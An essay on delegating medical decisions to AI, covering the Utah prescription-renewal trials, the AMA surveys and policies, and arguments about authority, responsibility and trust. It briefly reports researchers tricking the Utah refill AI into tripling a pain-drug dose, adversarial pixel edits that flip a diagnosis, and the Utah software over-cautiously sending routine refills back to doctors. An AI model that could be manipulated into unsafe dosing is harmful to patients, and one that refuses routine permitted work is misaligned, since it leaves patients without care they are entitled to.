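# Letting AI Make Medical and Reproductive Decisions: Moral Authority, Delegation and Human Responsibility

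## What it means for an algorithm to decide about a patient

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is software that has learned patterns from large collections of records, images or text and applies them to new patients. Clinicians use it to summarise charts and suggest diagnoses, fertility clinics use it to rank embryos, and health insurers use it to help decide whether a policy covers a treatment. In the United States, several companies have begun trials intended to eventually let software renew prescriptions without a doctor reviewing them first.

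Some medical and reproductive decisions largely determine whether or how a person lives, such as whether to continue life support, which cancer treatment to try, or which embryo to transfer. The argument about AI in medicine is mostly about who should have the authority to make these decisions. Its concepts are easier to see in a routine case, such as a request to renew a blood-pressure drug.

### Predicting, recommending, deciding, acting

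Suppose a woman of 61 has taken lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, for six years. Her tablets run out on Friday, and she asks her clinic for another 90 days' supply. Lisinopril can raise the level of potassium in the blood, occasionally enough to disturb the heartbeat, and weak kidneys or certain other drugs make that more likely. These risks need to be checked before the pharmacy fills the order.

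Part of the work is predicting how likely the patient's potassium is to reach a dangerous level over the next three months. A recommendation names an action, such as renewing her prescription now or testing her blood first. A decision settles which of those will happen, and carrying it out means sending the order to the pharmacy or the laboratory. In an ordinary clinic one doctor does all of this in about a minute, and people seldom notice that the steps are separate.

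Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have drawn similar distinctions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions a machine can take over into gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers have to choose which of these to automate and how far, and their choice changes the work that people still do. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently accomplishes a function a human formerly carried out. By that definition, a program that fetches the woman's last blood test and one that issues the prescription are both automation, so we can't tell who decides on a renewal just from knowing that a clinic has "automated its renewals".

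Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a value judgment that is easy to miss. Suppose the software puts the chance of dangerous potassium at 3%. Someone still has to choose the cut-off above which the patient must be tested before the prescription is renewed. Let H be how bad it would be to renew and cause the harm, and D how bad it would be to delay a renewal that would have been harmless (a wasted trip, a few missed tablets). If the probability of harm is p, it is better to test first when p × H > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (D + H). A programmer who sets the cut-off at 5% has in effect treated the harm as 19 times as bad as the needless delay. A patient who lives two hours from the nearest laboratory might prefer a different ratio, and more data about potassium would not show that she was wrong.

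### Four degrees of delegation

A clinic can hand over more or less of this work. At the least, the AI gathers facts. It confirms who the woman is, lists her other drugs and flags that her last blood test is 14 months old; the doctor reads the summary and does everything else. Even this summary has some influence over the outcome. If it omits the ibuprofen that she buys at the supermarket, which can strain the kidneys of someone on lisinopril, the doctor will probably not think to ask about it. Software that does more starts with the same work. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the system that the company August AI is testing in Utah verifies identity, compares the request with data from Surescripts (a network that carries US prescription records) and screens for drug interactions and suicidality. It then authorises the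 refill itself, and in the first phase a licensed prescriber reviews that refill before it reaches the patient.

With more delegation, the AI recommends an action. The doctor's screen shows "renew for 90 days" beside the summary, and nothing happens until she agrees. This is decision support, in which the software supplies a prediction or recommendation and the clinician decides.

An AI that acts unless vetoed reverses the default of decision support, under which a doctor who never gets to a request has in practice withheld the drug. A prescription renewal might wait in her queue until six in the evening and then go to the pharmacy unless she has stopped it. If she opens the case and lets it through, she has reviewed it. If she spends the afternoon on an emergency, the renewal goes out without any clinician having looked at it, and for that patient the system was an autonomous clinical AI,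 however the clinic describes it.

Finally, the AI may act alone. The order goes out at once, and a doctor sees it afterwards in a batch or a sample, or never. Later review can uncover a pattern of errors and lead someone to repair the system, but this patient will already have taken the tablets. People chose which drugs and patients the software may handle and where to put the cut-off, but they were deciding about a class of cases, and nobody decided about this woman in particular.

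Real systems mix these degrees. According to Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?*, any request in the August AI trial that raises a safety concern leaves the automated route and returns to a clinician. The question of whether "the AI" decides is therefore too coarse, because the answer can change from one patient to the next.

### Who holds authority today

The patient exercises her authority through informed consent. A clinician must explain what a treatment is for, its main risks and the alternatives, including no treatment. An adult who can understand and weigh that information may then accept or refuse, even for reasons the clinician finds foolish. However, consent only gives permission for treatment and does not entitle her to whatever drug she requests.

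The clinician's authority comes from a licence and the professional duties attached to it. State and federal laws in the United States restrict prescribing to licensed medical professionals, which in practice means doctors, physician assistants and some nurse practitioners (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Associated Press, 2026). A licensed prescriber must meet a standard of care and answer to a board that can take the licence away. Supporters of AI prescribing told Perrone that the law should now accommodate it. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect already given a medical licence to something that is not human. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a review of state policy by the law firm Holland & Knight, found that states will let AI support care and sometimes deliver it, but still expect licensed humans to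 be accountable.

So a renewal needs both the patient and the doctor to agree. The woman can stop taking lisinopril, her doctor can decline to renew it, and neither can overrule the other. An AI that renews prescriptions replaces the doctor's agreement, but the patient's is still formally required. It is less clear whether her consent is still informed if she believes that a doctor checked the request.

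A patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia cannot consent, so a surrogate decides for her. The surrogate may be a relative, someone she named in advance or a court-appointed guardian. The surrogate should choose what she would have chosen (substituted judgement) or, if nobody can tell, what would be best for her. Countries have different rules on who may act as a surrogate and how far doctors must follow the surrogate's decisions.

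Knowing the most does not by itself give someone authority over a medical decision. A pharmacist may understand the interactions of lisinopril better than the doctor who prescribes it. The doctor knows far more than the patient about strokes, but the patient decides whether a lower risk of stroke is worth the dry cough that the drug gives some people. Expertise is knowledge of what is likely to happen, while decisional authority is the recognised right to settle what will be done. A program that predicted dangerous potassium levels better than every doctor in the country would have expertise on potassium, but the case for letting it decide would also need the premise that the best predictor should have the final word. That premise is fairly plausible for lisinopril, where nearly everyone wants the same result, but much less plausible for a choice between another round of chemotherapy and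 a hospice, where patients with identical prospects want different things.

### How a recommendation comes to settle the matter

An algorithm can in effect make a treatment decision while a clinician keeps formal authority over it. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, discuss a "digital tumour board", a neural network that scores radiation, surgery and drug treatment for a patient with breast cancer. They imagine a clinician who disagrees with its recommendation but follows it because, in her experience, the system has always been correct. She signs the order, but the system has de facto authority because its recommendation determined the treatment.

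Bleher and Braun's case is imagined, so it isn't evidence of how often clinicians behave this way, but it does show why the behaviour is hard to condemn. If a system has been right 200 times in a row, a doctor's disagreement with it is some reason to think the doctor is wrong. But the tumour board's network learned from physicians' past treatment decisions, and its scores estimate how probable each option is given those decisions. A clinician who defers to it is partly deferring to those physicians' habits, including any assumptions they made about how much suffering a longer life is worth.

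Fear of a lawsuit, like trust in the software, can lead a doctor to follow its recommendation. If she overrides it and turns out to be wrong, the written recommendation in the file can be used against her. In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, resolved to seek laws that would protect physicians from liability when they decline to follow an AI recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The resolution suggests that AMA members see this pressure as real, though it does not show how strong the pressure is.

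In some arrangements the clinician's signature has become little more than a formality. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) quotes the head of a company in another Utah trial as saying that each prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it.

### Kinds of responsibility

The AI might recommend renewing the woman's lisinopril, and the doctor might approve it in four seconds, while a recent test showing high potassium sits unread in another hospital's records. If she then collapses, people who ask "who is responsible?" may be asking any of several questions.

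Causal responsibility concerns what brought about the harm, and here the missing record, the software and the doctor's click all contributed. A neural network can make the causes hard to trace fully, since even its developers may struggle to reconstruct why it produced a given output. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. On the traditional account, which Bleher and Braun trace to Aristotle, a person deserves blame only if they had enough control over the act and enough knowledge of what might follow. The doctor had enough control, but people would argue about whether she had enough knowledge or should have sought it.

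Bleher and Braun treat legal responsibility as a further dimension of responsibility. It mainly concerns compensation, and the law can impose it without blame. They borrow Daniel Tigard's example of pet owners, who are commonly held responsible for damage their pets do even when they had no direct control over the animal. Several parties can also be legally liable at once. In a German hospital, the head physician is legally responsible for the department and the management for staff and equipment, but a patient may still sue the attending physician personally for malpractice.

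Professional responsibility can arise even when no one is injured. A doctor who approves every renewal unread fails in her duty even if all her patients stay well. Her licensing board may discipline her for this, which it cannot do to software.

These kinds of responsibility can fall to different people, and Bleher and Braun call the resulting uncertainty a diffusion of responsibility. They argue that if it is handled badly, it can lead to a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions of blame. A patient usually wants answerability first, meaning someone she can ask to justify the decision and who will accept the consequences.

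### How many doctors use AI

News reports on American doctors' use of AI give two figures for 2026, 72% and 81%. Both come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* ("augmented intelligence" is the association's preferred name for AI). Between 15 January and 2 February, the association showed 1,692 physicians a list of 17 uses of AI and asked which they currently incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered that question, 72% picked at least one. The 81% figure, which the survey report labels "any awareness or use", adds the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

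| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one AI use | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure which tools the practice offers | not an option | 18% | 9% |
| No AI use | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| Physicians answering | 1,081 | 1,183 | 1,342 |

The confusion began with the AMA's own press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), which presents the 81% as physicians who use AI in their practices and compares it with 38% in 2023, a figure that covers only doctors who named a use. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* (2026) gives the 72%, which is a better measure of actual use. The more comparable rise since 2023 is therefore from 38% to 72%. This comparison is still slightly inexact because the AMA lengthened the list of uses from 15 to 17 and began to count partly completed questionnaires.

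Most of this use is at the fact-gathering end of delegation. Doctors most often reported using AI to summarize medical research and standards of care (39%, up from 13% in 2024). Another common use was drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), followed by summarizing charts (28%). Only 17% reported using it to help with diagnosis, up from 12%. The answers are self-reported, and the AMA did not check them against what the doctors' employers had installed. This question also did not cover how often doctors follow the software's suggestions, so the survey gives no estimate of how much authority the software has in practice.

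### Four views of who should decide

There are four competing views on who or what should have authority over medical decisions as software improves. The first would give authority to any AI system that performs well enough. If software renews lisinopril prescriptions with less harm than doctors do, supporters of this view see little reason to keep requiring a doctor's approval. The second keeps decisions with clinicians. The AMA took this position in June 2026, when it adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and never an autonomous decision-maker. The third bases authority on the patient's values. Its supporters object to machine paternalism, in which a system imposes a ranking of outcomes that the patient has not chosen and may not share. The fourth would grant authority task by task, so that one program might renew a blood-pressure drug alone while another only gathers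 facts for a cancer clinic. The AMA has moved some way towards this view too. Its October 2026 framework, which Kallur summarises in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, has health-care providers begin by identifying the function that the AI performs. The framework rests on the principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", which supporters of the first view could also accept.

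## The case for letting AI decide when it performs well enough

Supporters of autonomous clinical AI believe that software, like people, should earn clinical authority through evidence. Company founders, investors, a think tank, practising physicians and health-policy academics defend some version of this view. They disagree about how far it extends, and several stand to make money if it prevails.

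### The argument step by step

The argument is strongest when it combines claims that different supporters make.

1. Who should decide depends on how patients fare, compared with the care they would otherwise get. Pavelle and Oskowitz (2026), in *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk*, ask whether AI is "safer than what we have now". They founded Doctronic, whose AI has handled prescription renewals in Utah since January 2026, and have raised $65 million from investors.
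2. AI working alone already equals or beats physicians at some of medicine's thinking tasks. Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, name five: questioning the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease.
3. When AI alone is better than physicians alone, a physician who corrects its work tends to make the results worse. Emanuel and colleagues make this claim too.
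4. There are too few clinicians to review every case, so a rule that requires review leaves some patients untreated. Alon Bergman, who proposes licensing autonomous AI, told Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute, that substituting AI for clinicians is "the only path that actually expands capacity".
5. Regulators can examine a system's decisions across all its cases and restrict it if patients come to harm. Caliri and Kennedy, in *A Vision for Healthcare AI in America*, propose auditable records and state boards with the power to impose sanctions. Both work at 8VC, the venture capital firm of Joe Lonsdale.

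Therefore, where a system has proved good enough at a task, the law should let it decide without a clinician reviewing each case.

The first premise is a moral claim, so no clinical trial could settle it. People who believe patients have a right to a human decision-maker, regardless of results, will reject it. The other premises are mostly factual and support separate arguments about outcomes, access and consistency.

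### Outcomes

Suppose doctors renew a million prescriptions a year and harm 300 patients by missing something, while software would harm 200. A law that reserves renewals for doctors would then cause harm to 100 more patients every year, and knowing that a human made the mistake would be little comfort to them.

A doctor could review the AI's decisions to catch its errors, but she might also overrule correct answers. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports Emanuel's view that the better AI becomes, the more likely a doctor who overrules it is to be adding an error. Whether her review does net harm depends on three rates. Let e be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the doctor catches, and f the share of the AI's correct answers that she wrongly overrules. If all mistakes are equally bad, her review does net harm when f × (1 − e) > c × e. If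 the AI is right 99.9% of the time, as in Emanuel's example, and the doctor catches half of its errors, she makes things worse by wrongly overruling more than about one correct answer in 2,000.

But mistakes in medicine are rarely equally bad. Suppose each of the AI's errors is a dangerous renewal, while each wrong override only delays a harmless one. If a dangerous renewal is 19 times as bad as a delay (the ratio behind the 5% cut-off for lisinopril), the doctor can wrongly overrule about one correct answer in 105 before her review does net harm. Emanuel's claim is therefore more convincing for a choice between two diagnoses than for a renewal, where an override may just send the patient for a blood test.

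The evidence that AI performs better comes mostly from simulated cases, as Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes in its account of the paper. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects that doing better on measurable steps of care doesn't always make patients better off. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved doctors' documentation but didn't lower the rate of treatment failure. Emanuel accepts that few studies have taken place in real clinics, and says this is because rules on regulation, liability and payment are lacking. Companies therefore need permission to gather the evidence that they must show to get permission. A trial can partly avoid this problem by recording what the software would have done while a doctor decides, but when the two disagree, researchers will see only the results of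 the doctor's choice.

Doctronic's published figures do not show that its software is safer than doctors. The company told Utah that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, and Oskowitz has called it "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. But measuring agreement treats the doctor's answer as correct, so even a perfect score would show only that the software did as well as doctors.

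A system's average performance also may not show which patients it fails. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that some regulatory guidelines suggest judging an AI prescriber on aggregate performance without requiring calibrated confidence for each prediction. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that about 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are correct. Without calibrated confidence, the system can't reliably identify the cases it should pass to a doctor.

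The Emanuel paper has four authors, two of whom have a commercial interest in its conclusion. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company that his son and co-author Neal runs. In a response to the paper, the physician Vinay Prasad also wrote that it is "absolutely possible" that AI will make some medical decisions better than most doctors.

### Access

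Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician at UCLA, argues in the Los Angeles Times that Americans are often choosing "between AI and nothing". He describes patients who run out of an essential drug and cannot get a refill, and bladder infections that reach the kidneys because nobody treated them in time. If he is right, an AI system could do a great deal of good even if it were worse than a good doctor. Zikry discloses that he has also joined Counsel Health, a company that uses AI to widen access to medicine.

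Caliri and Kennedy apply this reasoning to diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. They say that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required one AI screening tool to catch at least 85% of cases, although ophthalmologists caught about 77% at best in studies. Only about half of eligible Medicare patients get screened. At those rates, if 1,000 patients had the disease, 500 would be screened and ophthalmologists would find at most 385 cases. An AI that caught only 60% of cases would find 600 if it screened everyone, though those 600 patients would then need eye doctors to treat them.

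Those who argue that AI would improve access to care assume that the shortage of doctors will persist. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital system, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Pavelle and Oskowitz write that training a doctor takes more than a decade. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) conclude that the shortfall creates urgent demand for AI that acts without review of each case. Bergman grants that AI can also help existing clinicians see more patients, but he thinks the number of clinicians limits the gain and that heavier caseloads could worsen burnout.

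Even if these forecasts are right, a routine renewal does not always need a doctor. Legislatures could let pharmacists renew more drugs, or doctors could prescribe lisinopril for a year instead of 90 days, which would cut a patient's renewals from about four a year to one. Pavelle and Oskowitz accuse people who insist on universal review of treating the shortage as permanent and acceptable. Their own comparison of AI with no care has a similar weakness, because simpler reforms might also deliver the benefits they credit to AI. They also cite 125,000 American deaths a year from patients not taking their medication. But patients skip drugs because of side effects, cost and forgetfulness as well as late renewals, so faster renewals would help only some of them.

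Utah's trial gives the access argument limited support so far. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September, about a quarter. The head of Utah's AI office told AP that the software had been overly cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors, so that share could rise. But the AI renews only existing prescriptions, so its patients have all reached a prescriber at least once. For those who still have a doctor, the AI's renewals should be compared with that doctor's. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, says that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds their medical history has changed.

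The Cicero Institute, a think tank that Lonsdale founded, has written a model bill for licensing clinical AI. Its summary of the bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, instead compares licensed systems with the consumer chatbots that people already consult without oversight from a medical regulator. This comparison is a good argument for supervising medical chatbots but a weaker one for letting AI prescribe, because a licensed system could send an order to a pharmacy, which an ordinary chatbot cannot do.

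Adam Meier of Cicero attributes much of the opposition to economic fears among doctors and other health workers. Doctors do have income at stake. HealthDay reports that a typical dermatologist visit costs $150 to $300, while the acne app on trial in Utah costs about $5 a month, not including medicines. Since both sides have something to gain, the most useful data would come from independent evaluators.

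### Consistency

Doctors' decisions vary with tiredness, habit and sometimes prejudice, and two doctors may treat the same patient differently without either knowing it. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose. An auditor could run a program on 10,000 past cases, change only the patient's recorded race, and see whether its answers changed. Researchers can test a doctor on a few invented cases, but not on thousands.

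This advantage applies only within a single system. A study reported by Penn LDI found large differences in how six language models responded to clinical scenarios, so a patient's treatment might still depend on which model her clinic uses.

Consistency also does harm when the answer is wrong. Suppose 100 doctors each have 100 patients on lisinopril, and two of each doctor's patients also take ibuprofen bought at the supermarket. If half the doctors ask about it, they will find about 100 of the 200 patients at risk. Software that never asks will miss all 200, and miss them again at the next renewal. A second opinion from the same software would not help, and an audit of its records might not reveal the problem either, since none of them mention the ibuprofen. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who make a similar point about Doctronic. They note that its public materials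 do not show that it can access laboratory results or physicians' notes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

Supporters can fairly reply that one repair to the software would protect all 200 patients, while changing the habits of 100 doctors could take years. But someone still has to find and fix the fault. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that security researchers tricked the system behind Utah's refill service into tripling a patient's dose of a pain drug. The researchers said flaws persisted after they alerted Doctronic. Utah's trial excludes pain drugs, so the service was not allowed to renew this prescription, but the slow repair is still a bad sign. Utah has relied on ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, to review the trial's results. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing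 physicians disagreed with the AI over safety concerns.

### Earlier forms of delegation

Patients already receive some treatments without a doctor approving each one. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds. Under a standing order, a nurse can vaccinate anyone who meets written criteria. New professions have also gained authority in medicine. Caliri and Kennedy recall that Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, at first listed only physicians as practitioners it could pay. Congress added physician assistants in 1977 and nurse practitioners in 1989, and Caliri and Kennedy want it to add AI.

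These precedents show that a doctor need not approve every case, but none is quite like an AI doctor. The defibrillator does one job, and a doctor chose it for a patient who agreed to have it. Most AI tools the FDA has cleared have similarly narrow tasks (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*), whereas a large language model can respond to almost any complaint. Anyone can read a standing order in advance, and the nurse can point to the line that justified the injection. A refill program that follows explicit rules can be checked in nearly the same way, but a neural network cannot.

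The nurse practitioner is the closest precedent for letting AI exercise broad judgement. She trains for years and can lose her licence, and her mistakes affect only her own patients. Bergman et al. propose some of the same safeguards for AI, through examinations and a supervised period in a clinic. But a single licensed model might be used for more patients in a week than a nurse practitioner sees in her career, so one bad licensing decision could do much more harm.

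### Routine tasks and life-shaping choices

Many supporters of autonomous AI defend it only for a limited range of medical tasks. Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped the trial would show where AI can help in "low-risk interactions in medicine". Pavelle and Oskowitz accept that human physicians matter enormously for complex diagnoses and for judgement about evolving conditions. Saag, in *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat*, would limit new uses to low-risk situations that follow an algorithm, perhaps including simple urinary infections.

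The Cicero Institute's bill goes further and would allow a suitably licensed system to act with full autonomy even in critical, time-sensitive conditions. Zikry reports that the federal government is seeking proposals for AI that would independently manage heart failure, a condition for which only 1% of patients receive the recommended drugs and more than half die within five years. Michelle Mello of Stanford considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's trial low-risk, but she warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use can quickly bring far more AI into medicine than people first expected.

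The size of the stakes does not settle how far the case for AI extends. A defibrillator makes a life-or-death decision, but nearly everyone who accepts one wants the same thing from it, so engineers can count its successes and failures. Suppose instead that a woman with advanced heart failure is deciding whether to have hers switched off, so that it will not shock her as she dies. Even a perfect forecast of how long she has left would not show which choice is better, because no data set contains a correct exchange rate between extra weeks of life and a quieter death. (The philosopher John Danaher defends delegating some tragic choices on other grounds, the moral burden of making them.)

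A shortage of cardiologists would not give the AI authority over the defibrillator decision either, since she could still make it herself. The shortage would be a reason to let software explain her options and, if it had performed well in trials, adjust her diuretic each morning without waiting for a doctor.

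## The case for keeping the decision with a human clinician

People can want clinicians to keep the final say without believing that doctors are more accurate than software. In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) accept that some systems may already be at least as accurate as professionals but still argue against full automation in medicine. They reject the premise that results alone determine who should decide, and base their case on moral agency and the explanations that doctors owe their patients. Other writers appeal to trust, practical judgement or dignity, and a reader can accept any one of these arguments without the rest.

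### What doctors' organisations want

After a debate among its delegates, the AMA adopted a policy in June 2026 that AI should assist and never decide by itself. According to Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today report, the delegates instructed the association to lobby for laws that would make AI tools part of a physician-led team, under the treating physician's direction. The AMA also opposes letting AI replace a physician's review when an insurer decides what to cover. It wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind each refusal and to audit their tools regularly.

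One delegate retold a colleague's story about a program that mistook a haemoglobin result of 11.2 for an HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and diagnosed diabetes. A doctor would probably have caught the mistake, but so would a simple software check of the test's name. Leif Knight, a delegate for doctors in training, conceded that AI may one day be more efficient than doctors, but she still opposed independent AI prescribers because of "the humanity of being someone's doctor". The American Academy of Family Physicians preferred further study to a resolution.

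The delegates did not settle whether a state should ever license autonomous AI. The June resolution calls for a study of such licensing, whereas a draft resolution before one section of the AMA (2026) in March had asked for model legislation to stop AI "providers" from obtaining independent licences.

AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), published in August, is more flexible. It lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians, including clinical judgement and preserving trust through human connection. But it does not aim to preserve every task physicians perform today, and it says physicians should help decide which responsibilities technology can safely support. The AMA's October framework on governance goes further in this direction. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, was blunter in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, where he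 asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Most people would say no, but that is weak evidence about whether AI should handle a refill of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted its current statement on AI in October 2025. The statement (WMA, 2025) endorses a "physician-in-the-loop" principle, under which a licensed physician must review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they affect a patient's care. Yet its preamble also accepts that AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently, as long as humans remain accountable. These positions are hard to reconcile. An automated insulin pump, for example, adjusts a diabetic patient's dose every few minutes. The preamble allows this, but the principle does not, because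 no physician could review each adjustment first.

"Keeping the decision with a clinician" could mean that a clinician must decide each case, or only that clinicians must be responsible for AI systems that decide cases on their own. The second meaning allows a good deal of autonomous AI, so anyone arguing for human authority has to show that each argument supports the first.

### Moral agency

Edmund Pellegrino, an American physician and philosopher, held that medicine has an "internal morality", a set of duties that come from its purpose. A sick person is vulnerable and asks for help, and the doctor who responds has publicly promised to use her knowledge for that person's good. Pellegrino called this promise the "act of profession". Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, argue that AI cannot make it. In Pellegrino's account, a moral agent must understand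 moral norms, act consciously and accept responsibility, and they think AI does none of these. If authority over a patient requires the ability to make this promise, AI may not hold that authority.

Verdicchio and Perin reach a similar conclusion from a theory of blame. They accept that causes outside a person's control shape everything she does. People hold her responsible anyway, partly because the prospect of blame or praise can influence how she and others behave. A program's outputs also have causes, but Verdicchio and Perin would blame only the doctor, because they think a responsible agent must be aware of its decisions as its own. A doctor can understand a reprimand because she can recognise what she did, whereas nobody would think that a program had understood one. People may still suspend, reprogram or destroy a dangerous system, but to prevent further harm, as with any other hazard.

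Floridi and Sanders, whom Verdicchio and Perin oppose, dispute the claim about awareness. They argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can be a moral agent without having a mind. But even if Verdicchio and Perin are right, their premise does not show that a person must decide every case. Suppose the insulin pump gives too much insulin one night and its owner is found unconscious in the morning. Nobody can sensibly blame the pump, because it is not a moral agent, but it does not follow that a doctor should have approved the dose at 3 a.m. The manufacturer can answer for the design, the doctor for choosing a pump for this patient, and the regulator for allowing its sale. The agency argument shows that responsibility has to rest with people, and these people were all responsible before the pump was switched on.

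### The duty to give reasons

Defenders of human authority can reply that a patient is entitled to an explanation of what is happening to her, not just someone to blame after an accident. They can add that only a person who understands the decision can explain it to her.

Verdicchio and Perin consider four arguments against full automation and find two of them inconclusive. One is that AI cannot be perfectly reliable because human beings label the data it learns from, but doctors make mistakes too. The other is that medicine may need intuition and creativity, but AI systems also sometimes produce surprising solutions. Verdicchio and Perin give more weight to the arguments about security and explanation. An attacker can reverse an AI system's diagnosis by altering a few pixels in a scan, a change invisible to the human eye. A radiologist has some protection against this trick only if she looks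 at the scan herself.

One argument for keeping the decision with a doctor starts from informed consent. A patient cannot weigh a treatment unless someone explains why it suits her case, and a doctor cannot explain a recommendation that came from an opaque neural network. Proponents conclude that doctors must understand how the system reached its diagnosis before acting on it, and that this requirement rules out replacing them.

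Verdicchio and Perin admit that doctors already prescribe some treatments without knowing why they work. They consider this different from relying on an opaque AI system, because a doctor can usually describe the evidence behind an ordinary treatment, however incomplete. But a hospital could also describe the evidence behind an opaque system by telling patients how often it had been right about people like them. The patient would still lack an explanation of the recommendation in her own case. Her doctor could explain why he accepted it, but he could only guess how the network arrived at it.

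How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose software renews a woman's lisinopril prescription under explicit rules. If she asks why, a clinician who had never seen the request could open the record and tell her that her potassium was normal in March, her kidneys are healthy and none of her other recorded drugs interacts with lisinopril. That would be a good reason, and she would lose little by hearing it afterwards. The duty to give reasons therefore requires the clinic to have someone available who can explain and reverse the renewal, but that person need not have approved it.

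It would be different if software chose between chemotherapy and hospice care for her. She may not know what she wants from the time she has left until she has talked it through with someone, and an explanation given after treatment had begun would come too late to be part of her decision. So the reply succeeds for most life-shaping decisions, and for opaque systems whose individual outputs nobody can justify, but it does not show that a clinician must approve every routine decision.

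The person who gives the reasons for a decision also needs some power over it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues borrow the phrase "responsibility choreography" for arrangements in which clinicians remain fully accountable for decisions they can no longer make. A doctor in that position could read the patient an explanation but could do nothing if the patient objected to it.

### Trust

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, argues that patients can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. Following Annette Baier, philosophers often explain this distinction by saying that someone you trust can betray you, while something you merely rely on can only disappoint you. If an insulin pump fails, its owner may be furious with the manufacturer, but the pump has not wronged her in the way a doctor would by leaving her worrying test result unread because he wanted to go home. Hatherley worries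 that as patients come to rely on AI for medical decisions, clinical relationships will involve less trust.

Trust is useful because patients cannot list in advance everything they want a doctor to look out for. Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, describes a patient who receives automated messages asking about pain, fever and medication after going home from hospital. The system may well catch the warning signs it asks about. A nurse who knew the patient might also notice what he had left out, and he could hold her responsible if she ignored it. Wagner thinks AI can be defensible and valuable when it supports clinicians who remain answerable, and he worries most about using it to replace them in caring for vulnerable or dependent patients.

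Supporters of human authority do not always mean the same thing by trust. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) quotes an op-ed about Utah's prescribing trial in which Whyte called trust the foundation of medicine. He added that patients must trust the technologies in their care to be safe, effective and subject to meaningful oversight. In Hatherley's terms, this kind of trust is mostly reliance, and well-tested software with a competent regulator could earn it.

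Patients might also place the fuller kind of trust in the people behind a system. The WMA allows for this when it suggests that patients who cannot realistically understand the technology may consent to its governance by trusting physicians, hospitals and regulators to protect them. This relationship is less close than one with a family doctor, but many patients have no family doctor.

The trust argument gives stronger support to honesty about who is deciding. Omeljančiuk and colleagues point out that clinical chatbots can seem attentive, sometimes more so than busy clinicians, and that patients may then assume the chatbots have obligations that they do not have. If a woman trusts that a doctor is overseeing her refills when no doctor is, the clinic has misled her, even if every refill is correct.

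### Practical judgement

Pellegrino divided a doctor's reasoning into three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues grant that AI helps with diagnosis and listing treatments, but argue that deciding what should be done requires *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for the practical wisdom to see what a particular situation calls for.

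Suppose a guideline favours seven weeks of daily radiotherapy for a 74-year-old man with cancer. During the consultation he mentions twice that his wife has dementia and cannot be left alone. A good doctor realises that this affects which treatment is right for him. She asks who could stay with his wife, and whether he would prefer a less effective treatment that let him stay at home. His wife's needs were not in his record, and he had not thought of them as medical information.

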